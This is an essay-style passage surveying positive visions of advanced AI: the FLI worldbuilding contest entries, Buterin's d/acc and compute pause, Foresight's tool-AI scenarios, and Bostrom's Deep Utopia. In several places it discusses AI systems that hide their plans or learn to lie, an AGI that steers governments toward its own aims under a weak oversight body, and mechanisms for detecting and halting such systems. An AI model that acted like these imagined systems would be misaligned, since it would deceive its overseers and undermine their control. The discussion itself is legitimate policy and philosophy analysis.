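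The institute advertised more than $100,000 in prizes. It offered $20,000 for first place, $10,000 for each of two second places, $2,000 for each of five third places, and $1,000 for each of ten fourth places. The judges could also award up to five more prizes of up to $2,000 each. These add up to $70,000, but the institute paid larger teams more to encourage collaboration. A team of five received double, so the total would have reached $140,000 if teams of five had won every prize.

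According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams took part, with 352 people from 44 countries. The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation that won a fourth prize, reports about 500 registrations. Many people who considered entering therefore never finished. The art requirement may have discouraged some of them. One reader of the launch post was confident about writing but said they had no talent for other media, and another doubted they could make anything decent in a reasonable time.

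The judges chose 20 finalists, and the institute posted their entries online for public comment for about a month. The judges then considered the comments when ranking the finalists.

### The entries as proposals for institutions

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute released a podcast series called *Imagine A World*. Each episode covers one of the eight entries that won first, second or third prize, and the host, Guillaume Riesen, interviews its creators. The institute did not endorse any of the worlds and invited listeners to consider whether they would want to live in them. The interviews are useful because the creators explain how the institutions in their worlds work and where they have doubts about them.

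#### To Light

Mako Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, won first prize with a world called To Light. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about it, he says he expects powerful AI systems to start making their own plans quite abruptly, and people may then be unable to turn them off. In his view, someone therefore has to persuade rival governments to cooperate before that happens.

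His solution starts with a safety test in which researchers decode how an AI system stores its knowledge, so they can question it without the system detecting it. They might discover that the system predicts humans will go extinct within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes such a finding would frighten governments into forming a global alliance, in which the best thinkers from many countries build a safe AGI together in secure virtual spaces. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours wearing light virtual-reality glasses, so people meet members of rival organisations as easily as their own colleagues. Yass thinks this could make an arms race hard to sustain.

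The alliance holds the crucial power during the dangerous years. Afterwards, an AI that wants what people want returns control to them and eventually merges with humanity. Everyone receives an equal share of the resources humanity can ever reach. A pill cures most diseases and greatly extends life, but people can refuse it and live in simpler communities if they choose.

The test is the most original part of this proposal and also a weak point. It depends on getting honest answers from a system that may have reasons to hide its plans. Yass says this could be especially hard with large language models, which learn how to lie before they learn to care what is true. The test also requires a dangerous system to exist, and researchers to catch it before anyone releases it. Yass says that building the alliance is very difficult and that the world probably couldn't do it yet.

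He doesn't claim to know exactly how the equal shares would work, or whether the world would need to keep redistributing wealth to preserve them. To resolve conflicts between people's desires, he looks to cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties who want different things can reach agreement, but he says the theory needs much more development.

#### Core Central

Seven researchers from two centres at Cambridge shared second prize for their entry, Core Central. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes their imagined future, in which a supercomputer under Antarctica hosts one AGI system for nearly the whole world. Core Central directs regional systems, called cores, and specialised ones for tasks such as health and education. Signals take time to cross the planet, so the lower cores make many decisions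 themselves. Most people deal only with friendly humanlike avatars, which work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on their world, Burden and his colleague Henry Shevlin explain how this came about. Several early scares with runaway AI lead to research on controlling it, and funding for alignment rises sharply from the late 2020s. Once the cores exist, governments adopt them because they raise living standards and a country that refuses falls behind its neighbours. By 2043 every government uses the system. When the timeline ends in 2045, countries are about to vote on merging into one.

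Governments still hold formal power, but they all rely on the same adviser, Core Central, which has its own aims. Burden says it tries to reduce inequality and nudges the world towards unity, sometimes through steps that are unpopular at first. The main check on it is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency with about 10,000 human staff who work alongside parts of the AI system. The staff watch for cores that stop pursuing their intended goals and make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. If a core goes wrong, Core Central would probably remove it.

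It's less clear what could be done if Core Central itself went wrong. An AI founded the agency that is supposed to check it, and Burden says the agency can keep an aligned system aligned but can't make one aligned. He hopes for a balance in which people restrain the AI while it restrains the worst in people.

Governments adopt the system in a quite believable way, because each country joins out of self-interest. But that self-interest also makes the vote in 2045 less free than it looks, since a country that depends on Core Central for its economy and hospitals can vote against a world government but can't easily leave. Burden says he still isn't sure how he feels about the disparity between countries that adopt the system and those that don't. Individuals face a similar problem, because they can refuse to share their data but would then give up some of the benefits. Some people in this world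 also want weaker, independent local AI, and Burden leaves that dispute for its government to deal with later.

#### Prediction markets, digital nations and AI advisers

Jackson Wagner, another finalist, thought that institutions should improve before AGI arrives. In his world, governments use prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices show how likely the bettors think each event is. They also use liquid democracy, which lets citizens vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust. Wagner summarises his entry in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* and recommends others, including those by Yass and the Cambridge team.

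Countries that adopt these methods make better decisions and grow faster, so rivals copy them, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. These more capable governments then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for building AI safely. Power stays with states and voters throughout, and no single AI system has to take charge. This works only if the reforms spread before AGI arrives. In the comments under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, Wagner admits that his story makes adopting the reforms look effortless, though he considers it a long shot.

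Some other entries change who belongs to a government. Conrad Whitaker and Tracey Kamande, from a Kenyan team, imagined nations that aren't tied to any territory, which the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on their world calls digital nations. The episode asks how low-income countries affected by climate change imagine their futures, and a nation that doesn't depend on land would appeal to people who may lose theirs. Digital nations resemble Nozick's voluntary communities, except that a citizen could in principle change government without moving house. But neighbours who belong to different nations would still share roads, a water supply and a police force, so somebody would have to govern the place where they live. Another finalist entry, which Wagner describes as activist and left-wing, includes a four-page comic about a society governed by sortition, which also spreads power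 widely, but through a lottery among citizens.

In Computing Counsel, a third-prize entry by a team of three, people have AI advisers. The Future of Life Institute presents it as a world where technology makes people feel more connected instead of leaving them lonely online. People who nearly always follow an adviser's suggestions have handed over much of their power in practice, even if leaving them the final decision sounds safer than a system like Core Central. It therefore matters who built the adviser and whose interests it serves. The fiduciary duty from the 2019 summit is one possible rule for such advisers.

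### Did the rules make it too easy?

The ground rules stipulated that AGI had existed for five years without a catastrophe, so every entrant started from a world where the hardest part of the transition had already gone well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected to this in the comments on the Future of Life Institute's launch post. He was happy for the worlds to be good, but he worried that entrants would make them good by changing facts that nobody controls, such as how hard alignment is or how suddenly AI improves.

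He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid. Many would have written about a less infectious virus, or about masks and vaccines that worked better than they did. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns strict enough to hurt the economy but too weak to stop the virus. He suggested that judges mark down entries that were "playing on easy mode" and reward those in which people start from realistic conditions and succeed through their own actions, even very difficult ones.

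One of the organisers agreed that success through human action was more interesting than success through luck, and said they would consider adjusting the rules. The institute had already added a note explaining that the assumptions were meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes. This is a fair defence of the format, because the rules fixed the outcome but not its causes, and the set questions asked for them directly.

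Other commenters thought the assumed outcome was impossible. They expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years or less, and to change the world too much for a balance between the US, the EU and China to survive. One reply used a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two years of the fast one. People would therefore live with AGI for about six years before growth becomes explosive.

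The arithmetic works, but it depends on a slow takeoff and a convenient definition of AGI. An organiser defended the rule by citing a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff lasting more than five years. By that figure, the contest was set in one of the less likely futures. He said the organisers had wanted to change one thing at a time and had never claimed their scenario was the most probable.

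The timeline did make entrants explain what caused some of the events in their worlds. Wagner had to place his political reforms before AGI, and the Cambridge team had to say when the money for alignment arrived. Yass says he could see no solution to the geopolitical problem before the contest, and that the challenge of the prize led him to think of one that might work. His account is some evidence that worldbuilding can help people design institutions, although he was the contest's winner.

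But nothing in the contest tested whether the causes were strong enough. Participants in the World Economic Forum's workshop had to see how their institutions would cope with an earthquake, whereas an entrant here could write that an alliance formed in 2035 and go straight on to 2036. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the stories were about large corporations and the climate, and thought that many contestants didn't realise alignment was a difficult problem. The rules allowed this, because they required AGI to turn out well but didn't require entrants to understand how it could go badly. One third-prize winner did understand. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute about his entry, Hall of Mirrors, he called it "extremely contrived" that people in the story handle AGI well enough when it develops so fast.

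A harsher critic under the launch post argued that a truly good future would frighten us, as ours would have frightened Benjamin Franklin, so a contest for familiar and reassuring worlds could only mislead people. One organiser replied that AI could transform the economy without causing a catastrophe or runaway progress within five years, and that many imaginable worlds fitted the rules. The rules excluded dystopias but didn't require a perfect world. In the Future of Life Institute's interview with Yass, Riesen says the contest was partly meant to make the popular image of the future more positive without ending up in "an unrealistic utopia". A commenter defending the contest added that an entry only had to describe 2045, which could be an early stage on the way to something much stranger. These replies answer the complaint about utopias, but Kokotajlo's objection still applies, because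 even an imperfect world may have needed enormous luck to get past AGI.

Lara Mani, who studies risk communication at CSER and brought the Cambridge team together, told the Future of Life Institute that the contest got some of her colleagues to think optimistically about these futures, which they had hardly ever tried to do before. They found it difficult at first and then enjoyed it. She was more cautious about practical results. Before Covid, she said, pandemic exercises produced long lists of recommendations that quite often never became policy.

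In 2024 the institute ran another creative contest, again with a top prize of $20,000. It asked for educational material about superintelligence and its risks, and received more than 180 submissions (Future of Life Institute, *Superintelligence Imagined*, 2024).

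## Independent attempts to describe a good outcome, 2023 to 2025

Entrants to the worldbuilding contest imagined the world in 2045 and worked out how it had got there. Soon afterward, several writers outside the AI companies started from the present instead and asked which kinds of technology people should build first.

### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm, but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. As an example, he points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed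 to save it.

Vitalik Buterin proposes developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. His political argument is that a community that can easily defend itself doesn't need a powerful protector, who might end up ruling it. His examples are Switzerland and the highland societies of Southeast Asia, which mountains helped to keep independent. If technology could provide similar protection, many centres of power could coexist.

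Buterin sorts defences into four kinds:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- Biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions.
- Cyber defence includes secure operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
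- Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post if people from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Buterin's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), includes a scene set in 2042. A new virus has appeared, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. People update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most carry on as usual, because filters and ventilation already slow the spread. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over two months later. In the earlier essay, Buterin had hoped for a world where public health wouldn't depend on compulsion.

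The scene is an easy case for defence, because a virus can't study the air filters and plan a way around them as a hostile AI system could. The environmental successes Buterin cites also came after people had seen the damage. If people can't recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure, they won't get the chance to learn from it.

Buterin accepts that superintelligence needs a separate answer. One option is for a single international body to build it, but he thinks people don't trust any institution that much. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven polls. The samples were small, and people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls don't represent the public.

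Another option is to have many competing superintelligences, so that none dominates. Buterin thinks this would be unstable, although it sounds like d/acc. Ethereum's community had to work deliberately to reduce the share of its most popular software from above 70% to below 45%. An AI system that improves itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to respond. Even if the balance held, humans could end up as the machines' pets.

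Buterin therefore wants AI that extends human thinking. It would start with tools such as drawing software that works with an artist step by step, then progress to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually to uploaded minds. He wants to go beyond ordinary tools because he doubts that people using them could compete with an independent superintelligence. He admits that the later stages are weird. He also wants an open-source movement to lead the work, because he thinks it would be dangerous to let companies read and write people's thoughts.

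### Liability, a pause button and public funding

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said society could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. In the sequel, Buterin considers which rules he would support in that case.

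Buterin would start with legal liability. If users have to pay for the harm their AI systems cause, they have a reason to choose systems that follow their instructions closely, and developers have a reason to build them. Some users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would consider extending liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it, which would encourage laboratories and data centres to improve their security.

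The main objection to any future built on tools or defence is that it lasts only while nobody gains by building autonomous agents or offensive systems. Liability would partly address this by making a dangerous agent more expensive to own. But Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he concedes that liability wouldn't restrain them.

If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. In one version, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a chip that stops it from running unless three major international bodies each sign a weekly approval. The same signatures would work for every machine, so a country would have no practical way to shut down a rival's computers while keeping its own military's running.

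Buterin distrusts central power, yet under this scheme any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. He says at least one body must have no military ties, but doesn't explain who would appoint the bodies' leaders or how anyone could overrule them. Liability and the pause would both give people time to build the defences. He calls them stopgaps because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

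Someone also has to pay for those defences. An open-source vaccine may benefit everyone without earning its makers much money, and Buterin worries that when communities vote on grants, the most visible projects win. His alternative, called deep funding, works as follows:

1. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Buterin thinks people are bad at large questions. He cites a study where people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000.
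2. Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions, so they have time to think.
3. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates the remaining answers.
4. The system combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers, and uses the result to divide the money.

This is one of the more precisely described institutions in the literature on positive visions, and a community can try it on a small scale before anyone relies on it. The general idea has also attracted some practical support. 80,000 Hours told listeners to its interview with Buterin about a programme that paid founders of defensive technology companies their living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

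According to the trade-press article *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, Buterin later proposed forcing the owners of powerful technologies to share them. He also supports adversarial interoperability, making products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. Decentralising power this way can conflict with defence, because forced sharing would also spread offensive technologies unless the rules distinguished them from others.

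### Laine and Hinder's six benefits

In their 2024 post "Positive visions for AI", Laine and Hinder complained that visions of AI's benefits had shrunk and offered their own. They described six benefits, starting with those closest to current uses of AI, and explained what would bring each about.

The nearest prospect is relief from routine work. People would hand over their tax returns and parcel deliveries to an AI system, which would consult them only when it needed a decision. Robots would wash the dishes, which Laine and Hinder think will take a lot of engineering and data but no fundamental breakthrough. They worry about the order of events, though, since AI could make art long before it could manage an inbox. For a while, employers might value manual work more than mental work.

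AI could also make coordination easier by doing work that now takes human time, such as finding a partner for a deal, negotiating and checking that everyone keeps their word. A jobseeker's AI could search every vacancy and negotiate with employers' AIs, which might also reduce the need to sort people into rigid job titles. Laine and Hinder extend the idea to war. Countries often fight when they disagree about who would win, so if AI systems could simulate the war, the two governments might agree on a settlement without fighting.

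That requires negotiation that takes little time or effort, accurate simulation and a way to enforce the agreement. Enforcement is the difficult part between countries, since no court can compel a great power to obey. A government also has a reason to hide its weaknesses from a rival's simulation. If the simulation shows that an attack would succeed, the stronger country may demand more or attack.

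AI could also spread the benefits of intelligence by giving everyone a private tutor and expert advisers like those who help a president. Laine and Hinder cite an estimate that human one-to-one tutoring raises results by two standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil into the top few per cent. They say only that it would be a big deal if AI tutors did as well.

The fourth benefit is faster invention. For the past few centuries, more people had more ideas, which created the wealth and food that allowed the population to grow. Richer countries no longer have more children, and the world's population may be shrinking by 2100. AI could restart the cycle if wealth pays for the energy to run more AI systems, and their ideas create more wealth. Laine and Hinder add that this cycle helps people only if it stays connected to the human economy.

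The fifth benefit is greater wealth and energy. Across 142 countries, life satisfaction correlates at 0.79 with income per person and 0.74 with energy use per person, both on a logarithmic scale. These figures come from countries where people still do most of the work. Laine and Hinder note that industrial countries needed a large, educated and prosperous middle class to be powerful, and that a country run by AI might not. Most people could then have far less influence over government spending, even at the same average income.

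Finally, people whose basic needs are met, perhaps by a universal basic income, could develop their talents and relationships. Laine and Hinder's examples of life after scarcity include the Victorian upper class, successful start-up founders and Burning Man, a festival in the desert. These examples show that some people use leisure well, but they don't show how a whole society would live if nobody had to work, because the Victorian rich had servants and the festival lasts only a week.

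One reader thought the post was too timid and expected a good outcome to involve uploaded minds and perfectly realistic simulations, including one of Hogwarts. A co-author replied that they had wanted to explain the forces that would make a future good, and admitted that describing the results in detail was hard. The focus on forces makes the post useful, because readers can dispute each one separately. But the post mostly leaves out the institutions, including who would fund the basic income and whose interests the AI advisers would have to serve.

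### Existential hope

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that began in the 1980s with a focus on nanotechnology, runs a continuing programme on positive futures called Existential Hope. The name comes from a 2015 paper by the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event.

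By this definition, a treaty that raised the probability of an excellent future from 20% to 60% could be a eucatastrophe even if daily life was the same the next day. The definition therefore covers institutions as well as inventions, but it doesn't specify what an excellent future contains.

Foresight has tried to develop descriptions of good futures through meetings and teaching. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a gathering in San Francisco that discussed subjects from AI in conflict resolution to human settlements beyond Earth. The Future of Life Institute lists a Foresight course from February 2025 in which people wrote scenarios for 2035. The course taught worldbuilding and backcasting (working back from a desired future to the present).

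### AI Pathways

In August 2025 the programme published two scenarios of its own. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* defines tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow, that speed up progress without replacing human judgment. For example, a tool might suggest a thousand possible drugs and leave a chemist to choose which to test, while an autonomous agent would order the ingredients and run the tests itself. The tool AI scenario explores whether such systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

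The other pathway is based on Buterin's d/acc. Many groups develop defensive technology, and better coordination tools drive progress in science, government and infrastructure. The Foresight Institute chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. Both scenarios run to 2035 and include a timeline, the conditions that would have to hold, and the tensions and trade-offs along the way. They therefore try to explain how the transition would happen, which many visions don't do. Foresight offers them for criticism and doesn't predict or endorse either one.

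Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote both scenarios, and revised them over several rounds of feedback. Foresight names 13 contributors to each. Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl advised on d/acc, while Cotton-Barratt, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind advised on tool AI. Taking part didn't imply agreement. The d/acc group also included two people from Foresight and several who were already building this kind of technology, so it was better suited to adding detail to the scenario than to testing whether the idea was sound.

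Foresight sought outside criticism by working with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario. It offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. Forecasts can show which milestones people consider unlikely, but not whether the resulting future would be good.

The objection about autonomous agents is especially strong against Tool AI. A tool has to wait for a person, so a company or army that lets its systems act alone may move faster than one that doesn't. The scenario's premise partly answers this, because if tools can supply most of the benefits, society gains less by taking the extra risk. But competitors care about relative advantage and may take the risk for even a small lead. Buterin uses the same reasoning to argue against slowing technology down, warning that whoever cheats most will get ahead.

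Combining the pathways might help, as Erkers discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Strong defences would reduce what anyone could gain by breaking a rule against dangerous agents, but only if defence takes fewer resources than attack. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists this condition as an assumption behind visions of stable cooperation, and warns of a last scramble for power before the benefits of abundance arrive.

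In 2026 the leading AI companies were still competing to build more autonomous agents. Their investment is good evidence that they expect to gain from autonomy, so tool AI is unlikely to prevail without rules that change those incentives. The investment is much weaker evidence against d/acc, whose proponents assume that some people will build dangerous systems and want to limit the damage those systems can do.

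## Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia and the question of purpose, 2024

Buterin's drawing software and Foresight's tool AI both leave people with something useful to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely, governs it well and makes good use of the wealth it creates. Machines can then do practically everything better than people can, so people's help is no longer needed. He asks what people would do in such a world, and whether their lives would still have meaning.

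Bostrom had left the question of purpose largely open in "Letter from Utopia", and Yudkowsky's Fun Theory had assumed that people could still find challenges that mattered. In *Deep Utopia*, an older version of Bostrom gives a week of lectures, students interrupt him, and the assigned reading includes a long story about a fox. Bostrom said in *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that he hadn't set out to defend a thesis. He wanted to help readers think about the question for themselves, so his own answer is scattered through the lectures.

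### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the technology that is physically possible. A "solved world" has reached that stage and has also dealt with its practical problems, including political ones. Bostrom also calls such a world "plastic", because people could reshape almost anything in it, including their own bodies and minds.

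People in a solved world would still have wishes that nobody could grant. If two billionaires both want the biggest yacht, one of them will be disappointed, however rich they become. But neither could get a bigger yacht by working harder, because machines would do the work better and more cheaply. Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental" for a condition in which human effort no longer serves any practical purpose.

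Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work. In deep redundancy, most of what people do outside work loses its practical point too.

In shallow redundancy, an AI coach takes the clients of a personal trainer who runs every morning. She loses her salary, which a basic income could replace, and the satisfaction of being good at something other people need. She still has a practical reason to run, because she will become unfit if she stops. Deep redundancy removes that reason. In *Deep Utopia*, a review of the book for other philosophers, Hammerton (2024) gives Bostrom's example of tiny robots that condition the body during sleep. The trainer would wake up as fit as if she had run, so running would have no benefit beyond the run itself. Studying would also be unnecessary if an AI system could edit knowledge directly into her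 brain.

Raising a child is a harder case, because someone else's welfare is at stake. Parents can't be fired, but an AI nanny might be more patient and better informed than any parent, and might never get tired. Bostrom, quoted in The Independent, raises the possibility that parents could then harm their child by doing the work themselves. A parent who turned down the nanny would have to explain why their own wish to be useful should come before the child's welfare, whereas the trainer can keep running for fun without harming anyone.

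Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His solution is a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because Bostrom supports it with historical examples. But wealth alone doesn't seem to produce such a culture. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would hardly need to work by now. Bostrom reckons they work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gains on consumption, including expensive goods that show they are ahead of their neighbours.

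A leisure culture isn't enough in what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, because many hobbies also have practical aims, and those would no longer need human effort. He told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities hold a life together the way an exoskeleton holds an insect together, and he wonders what would give people's lives shape without them.

### What could fill a life

Bostrom's answer has several layers, each of which responds to an objection that the one before leaves open.

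Bostrom begins with pleasure. People in a solved world could feel far better than anyone does now, through drugs or direct changes to the brain. He thinks philosophers dismiss this too quickly, and that pleasure might matter more than anything else on his list. It would also keep people with nothing to do from being bored and miserable. But many people want their happiness to be about something, and they wouldn't envy a contented drug user lying alone in a dark room.

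With what Bostrom calls experience texture, people could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, as believers do in some traditional accounts of heaven. Contemplation alone would still leave them as spectators. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. According to Alexander, Bostrom is unsure but suggests that people could change what they find interesting so that they appreciate ever finer distinctions. Some pleasures also don't depend on novelty. Bostrom thinks a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

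People could therefore also do things for their own sake, such as walking a dog or playing the piano. This would make life less passive, but little is at stake in a walk. Some people want a goal that takes effort and that they might fail to reach.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose. A golfer takes on the pointless goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and accepts a rule against carrying it there by hand. In a solved world, the rules would also forbid asking an AI system to do it. Climbers already accept a similar limit when they walk up a mountain that a helicopter could reach. There is some psychological support for this idea. *Against frictionless AI*, a 2026 article on the value of effort, notes that working at something can make it feel meaningful even when the task is objectively meaningless. But a person who wants their effort to make a real difference could accept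 that games would feel meaningful and still be dissatisfied.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Suppose a computer could use a weightlifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years. The contest would then depend on who never missed a session. If athletes could also buy better bodies, most of the competition would be over what the rules allowed. Chess has stayed popular although machines now beat every human player, so people evidently don't mind that a machine could do better. But chess players still don't know which of them will win, and Alexander expects this uncertainty to disappear.

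The last layer is meant to supply purposes that people haven't simply made up. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself. She can't delegate it to a machine, because then Ben wouldn't get what he wants. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a couple who might be disappointed to learn that their friend's wedding speech came from an AI system, however good it was. Traditions can work the same way, since robots performing a community's rituals wouldn't keep its tradition alive. The trainer might have a real reason to run if her sister wanted them to finish a race together.

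Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, because the first person creates the need just to give the second a purpose. He thinks religious practice is a stronger example, but he worries that superintelligence might settle which religion is true. If people knew exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church could feel like an administrative chore.

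A further difficulty is that purposes of this kind exist only while people want things from each other, and Bostrom expects some people to find AI companions more compelling than human ones. He admits that the idea repels many people at first, but he isn't sure whether their reaction reflects something important or only how they grew up.

Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. Urgent problems now hide these values, as the sun hides the stars during the day. It would be wrong to give them much weight while people are hungry or at war, but they could reasonably matter more once those emergencies are over. McCluskey's *Book review* instead favours people becoming less attached to having a purpose at all.

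### Meaning without making a difference

A person can have purposes and still ask whether their life means anything. According to Hammerton, Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good and produce value by being so directed. By that standard, deep redundancy would be a serious loss, because machines would produce the value whether or not people helped.

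Bostrom asks why producing value should be necessary for a meaningful life. He suggests that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would offer more chances to do so than ours. In his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", a meaningful life is roughly one with a purpose that takes up much of it and reaches beyond everyday concerns. Under this theory, someone could have a meaningful life without improving anything.

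Hammerton accepts that this theory is plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that intense and beautiful experiences could make up for any loss of meaning. Judging whether they would requires a way to weigh meaning against pleasure when assessing a whole life, which Bostrom doesn't provide. A reader who agrees with Metz therefore has little reason to change their mind.

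### Danaher's two utopias

Five years earlier, the Irish legal scholar John Danaher had approached the same problem by starting with work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hurry to automate it. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life. He thinks it could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, and let others manipulate and dominate them. It could also turn people into what he calls moral patients, who receive benefits but don't bring about change themselves.

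Danaher considers two ways to respond. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to stay useful. They would live longer, explore space and perhaps find new forms of art and science. In a virtual utopia, people stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other activities in worlds built for the purpose. He argues at length for each but prefers the virtual one. According to *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019), he rejects the cyborg option because it would make people too dependent on technology and would keep them working, which he thinks harms them.

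Bostrom's idea of deep redundancy suggests another problem with the cyborg utopia. A cyborg stays useful only while a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Buterin's plan to keep people competitive by connecting their brains to computers depends on the same condition.

Danaher's virtual utopia relies heavily on what Bostrom later called artificial purpose. Danaher answers the complaint that games aren't real by arguing that much of what people call reality is already virtual, and that many supposedly virtual things are real. Bostrom more readily grants that golf's goal is artificial, so he goes on to look for purposes that come from other people.

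Danaher's critics mostly object to his starting point. John Fanning, who wrote the Dublin review, thinks he relies too much on a Gallup poll in which only 15% of workers worldwide counted as engaged by their jobs. Fanning's concern is that a survey can mislead when it forces a single answer to a complicated question. *AI, automation and the lightening of work* makes a similar objection to other writers who want to abolish work, arguing that they exaggerate its downsides and overlook how technology could make jobs better. If that is right, even shallow redundancy would take away something valuable, and a society might reasonably decide to keep some work.

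### Would the world stay solved?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom worries about the wrong problem. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that evolution requires only that some individuals reproduce faster than others and that their descendants inherit the traits responsible. An AI system that could copy itself and pass on a stable design would meet both conditions. If its copies multiplied faster than they disappeared, their number would grow exponentially.

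More space wouldn't solve this for long. Even if a civilisation expanded at nearly the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow it. Beings with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with that population for resources. In Schwitzgebel's example, a superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy would face ten thousand others with different plans for it.

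In such a world people would have plenty to strive for. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that the competition would be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But scarcity would return, along with many of the problems that a solved world had supposedly left behind. Preventing this would require limiting copying everywhere and indefinitely, which would take a very powerful institution. Bostrom's assumption that people govern superintelligence well therefore has to include an answer to how copying would be limited, one of the hardest questions about such a world.

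Scarcity could also persist for more ordinary reasons. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that land would still be limited, and that in a world with superintelligence but no space settlement, housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries now.

In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson also doubts the premise, calling it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings. He thinks Bostrom's list of values is particular to left-leaning academics in rich Western countries today. Many people in the past would have asked about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and Bostrom says little about these. Hanson expects future values to be at least as unfamiliar as those of the past. This weakens the book as a guide to what people will want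 in the distant future, though it could still help people alive now work out what they value.

### Should the book have dealt with institutions?

Bostrom describes how people might live after superintelligence in more depth than almost any earlier writer, but he says little about which institutions they would have, how they would get there or who would decide. He did this deliberately, telling Clearer Thinking that the book "brackets" the problems of aligning AI, governing it and treating digital minds well so that he could ask what comes next.

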